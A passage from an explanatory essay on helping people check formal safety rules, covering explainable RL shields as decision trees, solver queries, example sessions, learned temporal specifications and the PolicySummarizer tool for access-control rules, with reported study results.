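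*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with explanations on three levels. The first is a decision tree that sorts states into four groups. In a *safe* state, every action keeps the risk within the limit, and in a *critical* state, only some actions do. In a *dangerous* state, none do, but the system has not yet broken the requirement. In an *unsafe* state, it already has. The second level is a set of smaller trees that show which actions the shield allows in critical and dangerous states. The third shows what could happen after a blocked action, even if the system acted as safely as possible from then on.

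In their introductory example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the operator wants to know why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. The second allows only braking because the distance is under 5 m. The third shows that the car would move to position 5 and then hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

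When the environment involves chance, the third level collects the most likely bad outcomes until their total probability exceeds the limit. In a game on a frozen lake, for example, the limit was 7.5%, and a few sequences with a combined probability of 8% were enough to explain why the shield had blocked a step north.

The trees are exact, so they lose none of the shield's guarantees. These are the sizes for five tasks. A tree's size is its number of nodes, and the last column is an average because a task can have several second-level trees:

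| Task | Entries in the table | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Second-level trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Splitting the tree into levels helps most on the largest task, where an operator with one question needs two trees, of 57 and about 45 nodes, instead of a single tree of 555. Someone reviewing the entire shield would have to read all the second-level trees, which together could have more nodes than the single tree.

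The small sizes also depend on good predicates. On the frozen lake, people supplied measures such as the distance to the nearest hole, so the trees could use "near a hole" instead of listing coordinates.

Rieder and colleagues measure how explainable a shield is by the number of nodes. They didn't test the explanations on people, but name a user study as future work. A tree of 57 nodes is surely easier to read than a table with 232,216 entries. But Siu and colleagues found that shorter rules didn't lead to significantly better judgements within the narrower range they tested, from 17 to 49 symbols, so a smaller tree may not always help people find mistakes.

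The third level seems the most promising for validation because it shows the environment model's predictions. An engineer who knows the car could spot a wrong braking distance without understanding how the program computed the shield. But the operator must first ask about the right action, and this level doesn't explain actions that the shield wrongly *allows*.

### Asking questions instead of reading formulas

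The best reply to these experiments is that people can check rules with a solver instead of by reading them. They can ask whether the agent can ever refund more than $500 and get either a proof that it can't or an example of how it could. In capture the flag, a solver could have found a losing plan whenever one existed, because the game defines winning exactly.

But the game is unusual in having an exact goal. Hurley and colleagues needed one to score the answers, and they treat it as a substitute for intentions that are harder to pin down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". A solver checks only what people think to ask about. Someone who asks about refunds over $500 won't find out that the agent can refund the same order twice. Questions about the order of events are themselves temporal formulas, so the person writing them can forget an "always" there too. Greenman and colleagues warn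 that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, no counterexample will appear.

#### Showing example sessions

A program can show people an example and ask whether it is acceptable, instead of asking them to read the rule. Suppose it isn't clear whether the refund rule allows two refunds after two approvals in a row, or only one. The program can show a manager the session "approve, approve, refund, refund" and ask whether the second refund was acceptable. The manager needs to know the company's business but no logic, and the answer rules out one version of the rule.

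*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which a person labels traces and answers questions in ordinary language, and a program works out the formula. The method has not yet been studied with human users, and it cannot yet handle wrong labels. Wrong labels seem likely in practice, since managers may disagree with each other or change their minds after seeing a second example.

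The choice of examples matters a great deal, since participants in the capture-the-flag follow-up produced many correct examples that didn't help them. Hurley and colleagues propose having a program look for traces that only just satisfy the rules. This is possible with signal temporal logic, which can measure how close a trace comes to a violation. For the refund limit, this would mean showing people a refund of exactly $42 rather than one of $10. Siu and colleagues suggest giving people several sets of rules and asking which one is right, so that they can't simply approve the only one they see.

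Explanations could also help people check formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa tested language models' translations of requirements into formulas, and had the models explain which part of each formula matched which part of the requirement. They also discuss a program that draws formulas as timelines, which could make a missing "always" easy to see. An explanation from the model that wrote the formula is less reliable, because it may describe the intended formula instead of the one the model wrote.

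#### Reviewing changes to authorisation rules

The clearest measured benefit comes from authorisation rules, which can be hard to read even though they have no temporal operators. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) gives the example of a musician who wants to publish some songs and lyrics from her cloud storage. One rule lets everyone read every file, and a second denies access to every file except the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. Together the rules make only those songs and lyrics public, but it takes some thought to see why.

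Their tool, PolicySummarizer, turns the rules into a state machine that accepts exactly the allowed requests. It then derives a text pattern from the state machine. In this case, the pattern describes the two groups of files. Such patterns can be long, so a language model simplifies them. A program then estimates how closely the simplified pattern matches the exact one by counting the requests that fit each. If the match is too poor, the user gets the exact pattern. The tool can also describe the requests that one version of the rules allows and another doesn't.

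In a user study run by the people who built the tool, participants reviewed changes with 93% accuracy on the hardest part of the task when they used the tool, and 39% when they read the rules in their original format. The tool helped less on the other parts. Participants also found the work less demanding with the tool, and 88% preferred it. The gain on the hardest part is far larger than any that drawing paths or changing the format achieved for temporal logic.

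The summaries' average similarity to the true set of allowed requests was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. A summary could score well and still leave out the one folder that should have stayed private. For sensitive data, a company would do better to require an exact match and accept a less readable pattern.

Asking a language model what the rules allow would be less reliable. Vatsa and colleagues gave several models sets of real cloud rules and 20 requests for each set, half of which the rules allowed. The models designed for step-by-step reasoning described the rules fluently but predicted only 59% to 68% of the outcomes correctly. Newer models would probably do better, but a fluent description would still be weak evidence that a model understood the rules.

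Guides and templates for writing rules may also help. *SoK* (2023), a survey of ways to write authorisation rules, describes an experiment in which 36 authors rated their satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 7. The average was 4.9 with a written guide, 4.6 with a template and 3.8 with neither. These scores measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, and people in the capture-the-flag experiment liked a format that didn't make them more accurate.

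Even a well-summarized comparison of two versions shows reviewers only what has changed, so they can understand a change perfectly and still approve rules that were wrong from the start. A first draft has no earlier version to compare with, so checking it still requires well-chosen examples and someone who tries to think of the worst thing the rules would allow.
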